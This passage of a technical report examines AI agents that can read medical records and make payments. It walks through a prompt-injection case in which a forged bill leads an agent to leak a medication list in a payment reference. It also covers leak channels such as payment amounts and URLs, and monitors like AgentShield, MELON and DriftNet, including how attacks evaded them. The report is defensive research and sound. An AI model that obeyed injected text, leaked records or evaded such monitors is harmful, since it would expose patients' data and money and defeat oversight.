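A changed health record can lead to injury, for example if an agent changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg and a doctor trusts the entry. Read-only access prevents such changes, but whether the records stay private depends mostly on what else the agent can do, especially whether it can send data elsewhere.

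### Assistants that can read medical records

Several consumer assistants can now read their users' medical records, though almost all offer this only in the US. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature for US users in July, and Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes a preview for US subscribers. Claude can connect to four health services, according to Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights*, and TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data* reports another connection from athenahealth, a company that sells record systems to doctors. *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity* (Pennic, 2026) describes a connector for lab results and clinicians' notes.

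Many of these connections run through HealthEx, a company that gathers a patient's records from different providers. HealthEx (2026) says users prove their identity with biometrics and a government ID, then choose to share their history with an assistant. HealthEx fetches the records through TEFCA, a US framework for exchanging health records, or through direct connections using FHIR, a standard format for medical data.

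Meta's Muse is the closest of these products to the household's agent. It already connects to bank data through Plaid, and in September HealthEx launched a connector that also gives it access to medical records (Pennic, 2026, *HealthEx Launches Health Record Connector for Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*).

| Assistant | Sources of health data | Developer's statements on separation and retention |
|---|---|---|
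| ChatGPT | US hospital systems, One Medical, Function, Apple Health | Can use records in any conversation, with permission; deletes synced data within 30 days of disconnection |
| Claude | HealthEx, athenahealth, Function, phone health apps | Doesn't train on HealthEx data or keep it in long-term memory |
| Copilot Health | HealthEx, wearables | Separate from other Copilot conversations; doesn't store connected records; keeps conversations for 18 months by default |
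| Muse | HealthEx | Not reported |
| Perplexity | Function | Not reported |

The entry on Claude's memory comes from HIT Consultant (2026). In both ChatGPT and Copilot Health, disconnecting a record doesn't remove what the user discussed in past conversations. The original holder also loses control of the data. NiaHealth, which offers a similar connector, warns that its own privacy policy and security controls stop applying once the data reaches ChatGPT or Claude.

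### Record access by scope

SMART on FHIR is a standard for giving an app limited access to a medical record. It works like the delegated access that banks offer. The patient, or a representative such as a parent, approves the app's request on the provider's own page. The provider's server then issues an access token, a temporary credential limited to certain scopes.

A read-only scope for medications looks like this:

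`patient/MedicationRequest.rs`

The word "patient" limits the token to one person's record, and "MedicationRequest" limits it to prescriptions. The letter r lets the app read an entry, and s lets it search for entries. The app would need the letter c to create entries, u to update them and d to delete them.

With this scope, the household's agent could list the owner's prescriptions. The provider's server would reject requests for allergies, lab results or doctors' notes, which have their own scopes, and it would reject any change to a prescription. A prompt injection can't alter these checks, just as it can't alter a card issuer's limits.

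Limiting a model's access to one patient's records matters most in hospitals. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, gives the example of someone telling a poorly secured model to ignore its instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV. A model with an access token for only one patient's records couldn't retrieve that list, however persuasive the request.

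An access token often lasts an hour or less, but an app can also request a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens after the patient has left. US certification rules have required record systems to support refresh tokens that last at least three months. A refresh token saves the owner from logging in for every question, but one approval can then expose the record for months. Letting the token expire also doesn't remove data the agent has already copied. For an occasional task, the owner is better off without a refresh token.

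When an intermediary gathers the records, the provider's scopes can limit only what the intermediary fetches, so the intermediary has to enforce any narrower limit on the assistant. Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists nine tools, such as "get_medications" and "get_allergies", whose names all suggest reading and searching. But the names don't restrict what the tools can do, and Anthropic warns that it can't verify that connectors' tools will work as intended or stay the same.

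### How read-only access becomes a leak

The medication scope wouldn't have protected the household from the forged electricity bill, because the attacker asked only for medications. The provider would have seen a permitted request for prescriptions, and the bank a permitted transfer.

A standard euro transfer has room for 140 characters of reference text. "Warfarin 5mg, sertraline 50mg, metformin 500mg" uses 46 of them, and the attacker would learn from it that the owner takes a blood thinner, an antidepressant and a diabetes drug.

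An agent can leak a record through any tool that sends information out, such as email, calendar invitations or web search. Even an agent that can only read web pages can leak one, because the address it requests can contain a medication list, and the attacker's server will log that address.

Payment amounts can also be used to leak health information. The household's firewall rules allow any amount up to 150.00, which gives 15,000 possible amounts. The choice of amount can therefore convey log₂(15,000) ≈ 13.9 bits, enough to identify one drug on a numbered list of 15,000. The saved-payee list makes this leak much less useful, because an attacker normally wouldn't see how much the family paid a saved payee such as the electricity company.

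### Separate agents for medical and financial work

The most dependable defence is not to give any one agent both the health record and a way to send it out. The household could use one agent that pays bills but can't see the record, and another that answers health questions but can't pay, send email or browse. The forged bill would then reach an agent that has no medication list to disclose. This works only if the agents don't share a memory or exchange free text, since either would give the record a path to the agent that pays bills.

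This makes some useful tasks harder. Neither agent could check a pharmacy's invoice against the owner's prescriptions or complete an insurance claim from start to finish. The owner would have to transfer the information between them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that even a milder form of separation is inconvenient. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the January design, which kept records in a separate space and never let health information flow back into ordinary chats. But people with access had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside that space. Someone planning meals in an ordinary chat, for example, might want ChatGPT to take an allergy into account. In July, OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with permission. Microsoft has kept the separation, according to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026).

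The January design also protected secrecy better than the quality of advice. In the health space, ChatGPT could use context from ordinary chats, so misleading text from outside might still have influenced what it told the patient. Information could also leave the space when users connected Instacart to turn a meal plan into a grocery order, since an order can reveal a medical diet.

### Controls on what leaves

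If one agent must both handle health records and make payments, the secrecy labels used by systems such as FIDES can block a payment whose reference contains text from a record. Developers need to check that a firewall prevents such leaks, because many were built mainly to stop harmful actions. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce rules outside the model. They rated all seven as covering harmful actions, but only CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS as fully covering secrecy, with the other four covering it partially.

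Labels can also block harmless messages, because they apply to everything derived from the record. An agent that has read about a nut allergy in the record couldn't request a nut-free meal until the owner added the restaurant as a permitted reader.

A small program outside the model could also query the record and return one of a few fixed answers instead of the record itself. For the restaurant booking, the agent needs "no nuts", not the history of the patient's reactions. If an electricity supplier keeps a register of medically vulnerable customers, it might need only confirmation that the patient qualifies.

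A yes-or-no answer discloses at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The program should therefore allow only a short list of questions and limit how often the agent can ask them. The agent then can't help with a question that nobody anticipated.

Claude's HealthEx connection follows a looser version of this idea. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) reports that Claude retrieves the portions of the record relevant to each question. This keeps much of the record out of the model's context in ordinary use. But if the model controls which portions are retrieved, an attacker who hijacks it can retrieve more.

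The owner can also decide in advance where the agent can send information. The agent might send health information only to the family doctor and the usual pharmacy, and use only the saved customer number as a payment reference. A hijacked agent could still send the doctor unnecessary information, but it couldn't send the record to a stranger. The owner would have to add each new specialist by hand, and the agent couldn't search the web freely after reading the record. These limits would make the agent less useful. HIT Consultant says early users of Claude's connector have used it to identify medication interactions, and a web search about an interaction discloses both drugs to the search company.

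OpenAI's approach is more flexible. Before ChatGPT uses another connected service in a way that could disclose health information, additional safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. This check comes at the right point, just before the information leaves. OpenAI says it tests these safeguards with simulated attacks but gives no success rates. ChatGPT also asks permission before using the record at all, but users can turn off this separate prompt by choosing to always allow access.

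### Experiments on medical advice

The strongest peer-reviewed experiment on medical prompt injection measured dangerous advice, not leaks. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

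Each conversation had six turns. On the third, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. Some instructions used details of the patient's condition to make an unsafe treatment sound reasonable, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment on the fourth turn.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%). Without an attack, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in four of 108. The attacks succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

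Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time adding the hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None recommended it without the attack.

These rates probably overstate the risk from a forged bill or a malicious web page. The program altered the patient's own message, and a real attacker would need something like malicious code in the patient's browser to do that. Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could only plant text in what the agent read, and they succeeded far less often. The two studies also used different models and counted different outcomes, so the difference in success rates may not be due only to the attack route.

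The samples are also small. The 108 attacks repeat 12 scenarios, and five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. All six models have successors. The models had no tools and read no records, so the results don't measure how often an agent would leak a medication list.

A health record can contain an attack on the agent that reads it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in images, metadata or invisible characters. Records often include scans and letters from several organisations, so an agent shouldn't trust every document in a record just because it came from the hospital.

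### Approving changes to the record

Asking the assistant whether its recommendation is safe is a poor check. In Lee and colleagues' study, simulated patients asked this on the fifth turn, and the unsafe recommendation persisted on the sixth in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. Someone outside the conversation has to approve a change that could affect treatment.

An agent could draft changes to a health record for a clinician to accept or reject. The clinician should see the old entry, the new one and the source of the new information. "Remove penicillin allergy, based on an email received yesterday" would look suspicious to most doctors, while an updated allergy list on its own might not. The record system should also keep the old entry so that someone can restore it.

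Requiring clinicians to approve changes takes up their time and delays correct changes along with false ones. A patient who has just reported an allergy could be at risk while the update waits. A sensible compromise is to display a new allergy immediately, marked as unconfirmed, but require approval before anyone removes an existing one. Changes to a phone number wouldn't need a clinician's approval.

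Anthropic requires connectors in medicine and finance to get the user's explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. This helps when users can recognize an error, as they usually could in a list of their own allergies, but fewer could tell whether a new dose is correct.

Read-only access to the hospital's record doesn't protect the health information that assistants keep themselves. ChatGPT lets users remove conditions and medications from their connected information, and Copilot Health updates a health profile when the user asks in conversation. If a prompt injection could trigger such an edit, the assistant might give advice based on a false allergy list while the hospital's record remained correct. OpenAI tells users to check important details against the original source, and that check would reveal the change.

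### Which privacy laws apply

Whether HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, applies to a health record depends on who holds it. The law binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the clearinghouses that process their data, along with "business associates", the companies that handle records on their behalf. When a patient tells a hospital to send records to an app of their choice, HIPAA generally doesn't cover the app's copy.

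Microsoft calls Copilot Health a direct-to-consumer wellness product and says HIPAA doesn't apply to most such products. City AM's *Big Tech wants to access your health records* says the law doesn't cover ChatGPT Health either. *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* (Broderick, 2026) describes a version for healthcare organisations. A company that handles records for a hospital in this way is normally a business associate under HIPAA, so the law can cover an assistant used at a clinic even when it doesn't cover the same model used at home.

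The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many products outside HIPAA. It applies to companies that offer a personal health record, meaning an electronic record that can draw on several sources and that the individual mainly controls. An assistant that combines hospital records with data from a watch seems to fit this definition. City AM therefore goes too far in concluding that users of the consumer product rely on company policies instead of statutory protections.

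The FTC amended its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024 to make clear that a breach includes an unauthorised disclosure, even if nobody broke in. A company covered by the rule must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also notify the FTC. A medication list sent to a criminal in the reference field of a payment would probably count as a breach, but the company might never notice it, because the transaction looks like an ordinary bill payment. If the owner runs the agent on their own computer, there may be no company with a duty to notify anyone.

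Some states have their own laws on consumer health data. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for users in those states who connect health apps to Claude.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data whether or not the company holding it provides healthcare. The company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process the data. It must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. In 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its January trial, and its July launch covers only the US. Europeans can still upload a hospital letter to an ordinary chatbot, and the GDPR then applies to the company that processes it.

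## Detecting an intrusion from the agent's behaviour

Some attacks will get past filters, firewalls and credential limits, and the owner may not notice, because a hijacked agent can report that it paid the bill as usual. Nobody will cancel a card or dispute a payment until someone notices the attack. An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in what the agent does.

AgentShield, MELON and DriftNet detect intrusions in different ways, and each caught most attacks in its developers' tests. But those tests used older models or synthetic data, and attackers who adapted have already beaten one of the three detectors. A spending limit can also save more money than a fast alarm.

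### What an outside monitor can observe

A program between the agent and its tools can record every tool call without needing access to the model. The forged electricity bill would leave several traces in that record.

| What the monitor records | What the forged bill changes |
|---|---|
| Tools called | The agent opens the medical record while paying a bill |
| Arguments | The payment reference contains a list of drugs, not a customer number |
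| Order | The medical lookup comes straight after the agent opens an email |
| Timing | Nothing, unless the attacker repeats the payment |
| Destination | The money goes to an account the family has never paid |

A bank would see only the payment, so it couldn't know that the agent had just read a medical record. But it might know that other customers had reported the receiving account for fraud, which the household's monitor couldn't detect. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a preprint from a company with its own detector, sorts 20 classes of fraud against paying agents by who could observe them. In six classes, the other party is who it claims to be, so checking its identity wouldn't help.

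They also ran a widely used agent security scanner on the four classes that should be visible in the agent's reasoning. It detected none of them, although it caught a jailbreak included as a control.

### AgentShield: decoys and an allowlist

Defenders of ordinary computer networks sometimes leave a fake file or password where no honest user would need it, so that anyone who uses it reveals an intrusion. Rassul and Rashid apply this idea to agents in AgentShield, which makes three checks before each tool call runs:

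1. It raises an alarm if the agent calls a fake tool. AgentShield adds three of these to the agent's real tools, including one called "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". They do nothing except return an error.
2. It raises an alarm if the call contains one of five fake credentials, such as an administrator's password, that the developer has planted in the agent's surroundings.
3. It raises an alarm if a value in the call isn't on an allowlist, for example if a transfer goes to an unknown account.

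The checks add less than 50 milliseconds per call and need no extra model. Only the third check would help against the forged bill, because the attacker uses the ordinary payment and medical-record tools, so the agent has no reason to touch a decoy.

Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield in AgentDojo with 512 attack runs on each of four models. It raised an alarm in 25.8% to 36.5% of the runs, depending on the model. Those rates are low mainly because the models ignored most of the attacks, which left nothing to detect. AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini (90.7%) and all 125 that succeeded on GPT-5-mini.

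The second figure is hard to reconcile with another part of the preprint, which lists no successful attacks on an undefended GPT-5-mini. The two counts may define success differently. If the 125 include runs where the agent's only mistake was to call a fake tool, AgentShield caught those by definition, and the 100% is weak evidence of how well it catches attacks that would have done harm. The preprint also reports a 10.0% attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini, which would be about 51 of 512 runs, not 129.

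Most of the alarms came from the allowlist. The table below shows how often each check fired. (The fake credentials didn't trigger in the standard tests, because the agents never opened files that contained them.)

| Model | Fake tool called | Value not on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 106 |
| Total | 82 | 458 |

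The allowlist therefore accounts for about 85% of these alarms. The preprint's results are mostly evidence for the kind of rule that an action firewall already enforces, although its title describes AgentShield as "deception-based". A program that checks payments against the list could also block those to unlisted accounts, which is better for the owner than an alarm.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs on GPT-4o-mini, which gives an upper bound of 0.79% on the true false-alarm rate. But those runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, and a task that raises no alarm once will usually raise none when repeated. Counting each task once gives an upper bound of about 3.8%. AgentDojo's tasks are also fixed, so a developer can put every legitimate recipient on the allowlist in advance. A household that hired a new plumber would get a false alarm because the plumber would not be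 on the list.

Rassul and Rashid then wrote 48 attacks meant to evade AgentShield, some of them designed with full knowledge of its three checks. They ran each attack in three languages, three times, on all four models.

| Model | Successful attacks | Detected | Evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

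The seven evasions had two causes. Llama sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, so it no longer matched the entry AgentShield was checking for. DeepSeek put stolen credentials into a password-change field that AgentShield wasn't checking. Both gaps are easy to fix, but an allowlist protects only the fields and formats its developer thought of.

The agents called fake tools 87 times in these trials, even though some attacks had warned them that the tools were traps. This is weaker evidence for decoys than it sounds, because one of the sample attacks told the agent to run a fake tool by name. A real attacker wouldn't write that instruction, because they would either not know the tool existed or know it was a decoy and have no reason to trigger it.

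No successful attack on the two commercial models evaded detection, but there were only 43 such attacks, all against GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. That result is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 8%. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand instead of using an automated search like the one that broke most text filters. They acknowledge that an attacker who uses only approved tools, values and recipients would get past all three checks.

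Fake credentials may be more useful to a household than these tests suggest. If the owner stored a fake card number in the agent's notes and the card issuer alerted the owner to any attempt to charge it, the alert would reveal a thief who had copied the notes and stopped using the agent. A monitor on tool calls can't detect such a thief.

### MELON: a second run without the owner's request

A decoy catches only an agent that touches it. MELON looks for a more general sign of hijacking, which is that the agent's next action no longer depends on what its owner asked for. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, a peer-reviewed paper, express this as

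P(action | owner's request, tool results) ≈ P(action | tool results).

In a normal run, removing the owner's request should change what the agent does. MELON tests this after the agent proposes a tool call and before the call runs:

1. It gives the same model all the tool results so far, but replaces the owner's request with a neutral one. The neutral request asks for a summary and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds.
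2. It saves every tool call that this masked run proposes. It keeps calls from earlier steps too, because the real agent may finish part of the owner's task before it turns to the attacker's.
3. It turns each call into a short description and then into a vector, and measures how similar the real agent's call is to each saved one. For an email, it compares the recipient and ignores the message.
4. If any similarity is above 0.8, MELON stops the agent.

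Suppose an attacker adds a line to a real electricity bill telling the agent to send 500 to a second account. The masked run proposes that transfer. If the real agent later proposes it too, MELON finds the match and stops the transfer. If the real agent only pays the bill, the attack has failed and MELON can let the agent continue.

In AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%, and that of the strongest attack from 51.03% to 0.95%. The agent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks with MELON, down from 80.41% without it. Also repeating the owner's request after each tool result raised this to 76.29% with almost the same security. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and so the cost of running the agent.

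MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks (9.28%). In all nine, the owner had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks pose real security risks, so the alarms were not mistakes. That is fair for an unchecked to-do list, but MELON could also stop a household's agent from paying a genuine bill. A genuine bill asks for payment just as a forged one does, so the masked run may propose the same transfer as the real agent, and MELON would then block it.

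Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed. In 73% of them, the attack worked through what the agent told its owner, for example by persuading the owner to buy something expensive. No tool call was involved, so MELON had nothing to compare. In another 15%, the real agent already had information that the masked run had to look up again, and the two runs' tool calls didn't match.

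The full title calls MELON a "provable" defence, but the proof applies to an extended version that makes *n* masked runs with different neutral requests and averages the results. If the average similarity is μ for harmless actions and the alarm threshold is θ, the false-alarm rate is at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With 100 runs, μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, this is about 0.03%, and a similar formula covers missed attacks. The proof requires the runs' errors to be independent, but all the runs use the same model and read the same text. An attacker may be able to mislead them all with one sentence, like the note to summarising systems that Nasr and colleagues used against MELON. Human attackers in their competition also got past MELON 69 times.

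MELON may also work poorly on some tasks. *MINE* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested several defences on a task where the model answers questions from documents that contain an injection. MELON blocked the attacks only by discarding the text the model needed, and the share of correct answers fell to 9.80% on one set of documents and 0.86% on a set with longer ones.

### DriftNet: patterns in the log

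MELON needs to run the agent's model a second time, which a bank or an investigator often can't do. A detector trained to recognise hijacked behaviour needs only the agent's log. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026, preprint) trains a small model to read a log of the agent's tool calls, judge whether an injection succeeded and identify where it entered.

For each step, the log contains the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result. DriftNet turns this text into a vector and adds four numbers that describe whether the action involves an email address or web address outside the owner's known contacts. A network with fewer than two million parameters then reads all the steps together. It gives the whole log a probability of compromise and gives each step one of four labels. For the forged bill, the correct labels would be:

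| Step | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the inbox for the electricity bill | Benign |
| 2 | Open the bill | Injection point |
| 3 | Read the medication list | Hijacked |
| 4 | Send 98.70 with the list in the reference | Hijacked |

The fourth label, "failed injection", marks an attack that the agent read and ignored. Unlike a simple alarm, the labels would show the owner which email to distrust and which actions to try to reverse.

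Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested DriftNet on 1,722 logs of tasks it hadn't seen in training. It detected 763 of 775 successful attacks (98.5%) and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947 logs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.983 out of a possible 1. DriftNet found the exact injection point in 98.7% of the attacked logs. None of its false alarms came from the 218 logs where the agent had resisted an attack.

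Reading the steps in order helped most when the agent obeyed the attacker for only one or two steps and then returned to its task. DriftNet caught 98.6% of these attacks, compared with 11.1% for a simple classifier that counted suspicious keywords and outside recipients.

DriftNet did worst in banking, where it detected 95.5% of attacks. Across all areas, most of the 12 attacks it missed were actions inside the owner's own accounts, such as freezing a card, which involve no outside address that could reveal the attacker. DriftNet gave 11 of the 12 a probability of being an attack below 0.12, so slightly lowering the detection threshold wouldn't have caught those 11.

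The main weakness is the data. A single language model, Llama 3.3, wrote all the logs, and they have only three to 11 steps. Logs set in the same fictional world, with the same names and companies, also tend to fall into the same category, harmless or attacked. Knowing only which world each log came from would be enough to classify 86.9% of the test logs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common category. DriftNet reads those names, so it may have learned some of that pattern. The pattern can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a log, so that result is more convincing.

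Attacks made up 45% of the test logs. If only one task in 10,000 were attacked, DriftNet would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one. Nobody has tested DriftNet on logs from real agents or against an attacker who knows about it. It currently analyses completed logs, so it may identify a fraudulent payment only after the money has gone.

### Bank fraud scoring

Banks have long used learned patterns to detect fraud by people. When a customer makes a payment, the bank's software collects facts about it, such as the amount, the payee, the device, the location and how the customer has behaved since logging in. A model trained on past payments, some of them known frauds, turns these facts into a risk score. The bank approves payments with low scores. If the score is higher, the bank may ask for another proof of identity, hold the payment for review or refuse it.

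Many of these facts fit agents badly. In Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders’ Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*, a bank's chief information officer says the software looks at typing rhythm, mouse movements and activity across channels, and blocks transactions that seem to come from a bot. An owner's legitimate agent is a bot, so the software may block it for behaving normally.

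Making the software more tolerant of bots would let more criminals' bots through, and criminals can also disguise those bots. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, a product manager at Entersekt, which sells payment authentication to banks, says advanced agents now imitate irregular typing and mouse movements.

A hijacked agent is harder to detect because it still uses its usual device, login and software, and fills in the payment form at its usual speed. In the forged-bill attack, only the payee and the reference would look unusual to the bank. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), a preprint, tested fraud detection on simulated agent payments. In these simulations, it detected 72.27% of compromised agents with valid credentials, which were harder to catch than some other kinds of attack.

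Companies have begun to sell detectors for this situation. Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* describes a product that combines what an agent declares about itself with signals from its device, behaviour and network. Feedzai, the seller, says banks detected 44% more fraud in their riskiest sessions without more false alarms, but gives no separate figure for hijacked agents.

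A bank could do better by comparing an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. If the agent has its own credential, the bank can learn, for example, that it pays four companies a month, always with a customer number as the reference. A payment to a fifth account would then stand out, whatever the typing looked like. But a new agent has no history, and any agent's habits may change whenever its developer updates the model.

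Human review works for household bills but costs too much for very small payments. The median payment that Srivastava and Paul measured was $0.007, because many agents buy data or computing services one request at a time. A human review costs about $1, which is small compared with an electricity bill but 143 times the median payment.

### How detection time affects the loss

Suppose a hijacked agent sends an attacker $200 a minute. If the owner or bank detects the theft and stops it after 15 minutes, the loss is 15 × $200 = $3,000. With a spending limit of $500, the payments stop after two and a half minutes, so the loss is $500 however long detection takes. For a steady theft of *r* dollars a minute, a delay of *t* minutes and a limit of *C* dollars, the loss is

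L = min(r × t, C).

A faster alarm reduces the loss only if it comes before the agent reaches the limit. In this example, cutting the delay from 15 minutes to five saves $2,000 if the agent has no limit, but nothing if it has one. The delay includes response time, so an alarm that goes off in ten seconds helps little if the owner is asleep and nothing cuts off the agent's access automatically.

If the attacker takes everything in one transfer, an alarm after the payment is too late to prevent the loss. AgentShield and MELON check each call before it runs, so they could stop such a transfer if the program blocks calls that trigger an alarm. A bank can also stop it by holding a suspicious payment.

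Slow thefts cause the opposite problem. An attacker who adds $5 to a weekly payment takes $260 in a year without coming near a $500 limit or making any single payment look wrong. Mao and colleagues conclude that the most damaging attacks on financial agents are often cumulative, and that detecting them requires monitoring over days or weeks. They consider such monitoring immature. A simple check would help a household, such as comparing the total paid to each company this year with last year's total.

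Criminals sometimes control an account for weeks or months before they move any money, according to the Entersekt manager. A spending limit doesn't protect the family's privacy during that time. For health records, detection mostly helps the owner find out what leaked and prevent further leaks.

### Logs that the agent can't rewrite

Detection and investigation both depend on an accurate log. A hijacked agent that can edit its own log could delete the line showing that it read the medical record, and DriftNet would read a log with the evidence missing. Mao and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs, in which any later change is detectable.

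The first step is to keep the log away from the agent. The program that runs the tool calls should write the entries and send them to a separate computer or service that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The agent shouldn't have a password for that computer or service.

Someone might still break into the log service, so the entries should also form a hash chain. Each entry's hash depends on both its own text and the hash of the entry before it:

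hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Suppose the first entry records that the agent opened the bill, the second that it read the medication list and the third that it paid 98.70. The program calculated the third entry's hash from the second entry's hash, so if an attacker deletes the second entry or changes a single character in it, the third entry's hash no longer matches.

An attacker who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, or cut off the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. To detect this, the program should regularly send the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the owner's phone. The owner can later check that the log still contains an entry with that hash. If the program sends a hash every hour, an attacker could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries unnoticed.

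A hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the program recorded its hash, but the entry may have been false when it was written. An attacker who has altered the program that writes the log can make it record a payment to the electricity company when the money went elsewhere. The owner can catch false entries by comparing the log with the bank's statement and the hospital's record of who opened the owner's file, since the agent's software doesn't control the computers that produce them.

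A complete log also creates a privacy risk, because it contains the medication list and every bill the agent has read. The log service can encrypt these texts and include only their hashes in the chain, with random data added to prevent guessing, as in AP2. The log also contains the attacker's instructions, which could hijack a language model used to search it.

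## Self-monitoring: using the agent's own signs of attack

In self-monitoring, a developer uses the answers or internal states of the agent's own model to detect an attack. This may reveal an attack earlier than tool-call monitors and logs, which show what the agent did, because the model processes the attacker's text before acting on it.

A developer can ask the model whether something it has just read is meant to redirect it, or have it compare its planned action with the owner's request. Both methods rely on the model's written answers, which the attacker's text can influence. The developer can also use a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the model has just read an injection.

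In tests, models have detected injections much more reliably than they have resisted them, so an alarm protects the owner only if it changes what the agent does next. Some of the highest detection scores are misleading, because a program that didn't use the model's internals came close to matching them. All these methods are meant for attacks that hijack the agent's context, and not for attacks that alter the system itself.

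### Asking the model about what it has read

In the NVIDIA preprint *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) describe a model that could detect conflicts between instructions even when it failed to handle them correctly. They told Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to respond only in English, and later asked it to rewrite its last answer in French. After one unrelated exchange, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and after eight it never did. But when they asked whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it answered correctly almost every time, even in the longest conversations.

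Their parallel input monitor (PIM) uses this ability. When the household's agent opens the forged electricity bill, PIM works as follows:

1. The agent's model starts working on its next step as usual.
2. At the same time, a second run of the same model reads the same context. Its only job is to report whether the latest message or tool result conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction.
3. If it reports no conflict, the program uses the agent's step.
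4. If it reports a conflict, the program discards the step, adds a warning after the bill and restarts the agent from there.

An agent with a bank account would have to hold every tool call until the check finished, because a program can't recall a payment the way it can discard text.

The check needs the user's request as well as the suspicious text. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the agent only has to report the question. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the question becomes a request for information, which may conflict with a company rule against sharing project details.

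### Checking the planned action

With a sequential output monitor (SOM), the model drafts its next step and then reviews the draft for violations of higher-ranking instructions. If it finds one, it suggests a correction and rewrites the draft.

SOM can catch mistakes that a check of the input can't. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, a model had instructions never to reveal a secret code. When a user asked it to describe its instructions as pseudocode, the model noted this rule in its reasoning and correctly understood the conflict, but still included the secret code in its answer.

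For the forged bill, SOM would compare the request to pay for electricity with a payment that includes a medication list. It has a good chance of flagging the list, which has nothing to do with the request. Neither monitor is likely to flag the new account number, because it fits the request.

The table shows results in AgentDojo. "Tasks completed" means the owner's tasks that the agent finished while under attack.

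| Model | Measure | No monitor | PIM | SOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Successful attacks | 3.69% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Tasks completed | 89.46% | 89.99% | 89.99% |
| GPT-5.3 | Successful attacks | 0.53% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| GPT-5.3 | Tasks completed | 85.25% | 84.30% | 84.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Successful attacks | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed | 86.51% | 87.25% | 86.72% |

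Neither monitor made the agents noticeably less useful. The security results are less informative, because few attacks succeeded even without a monitor. If the percentages are based on AgentDojo's 949 test cases, as they appear to be, 35 attacks succeeded against Gemma, five against GPT-5.3 and none against Claude. SOM prevented only one of the five against GPT-5.3.

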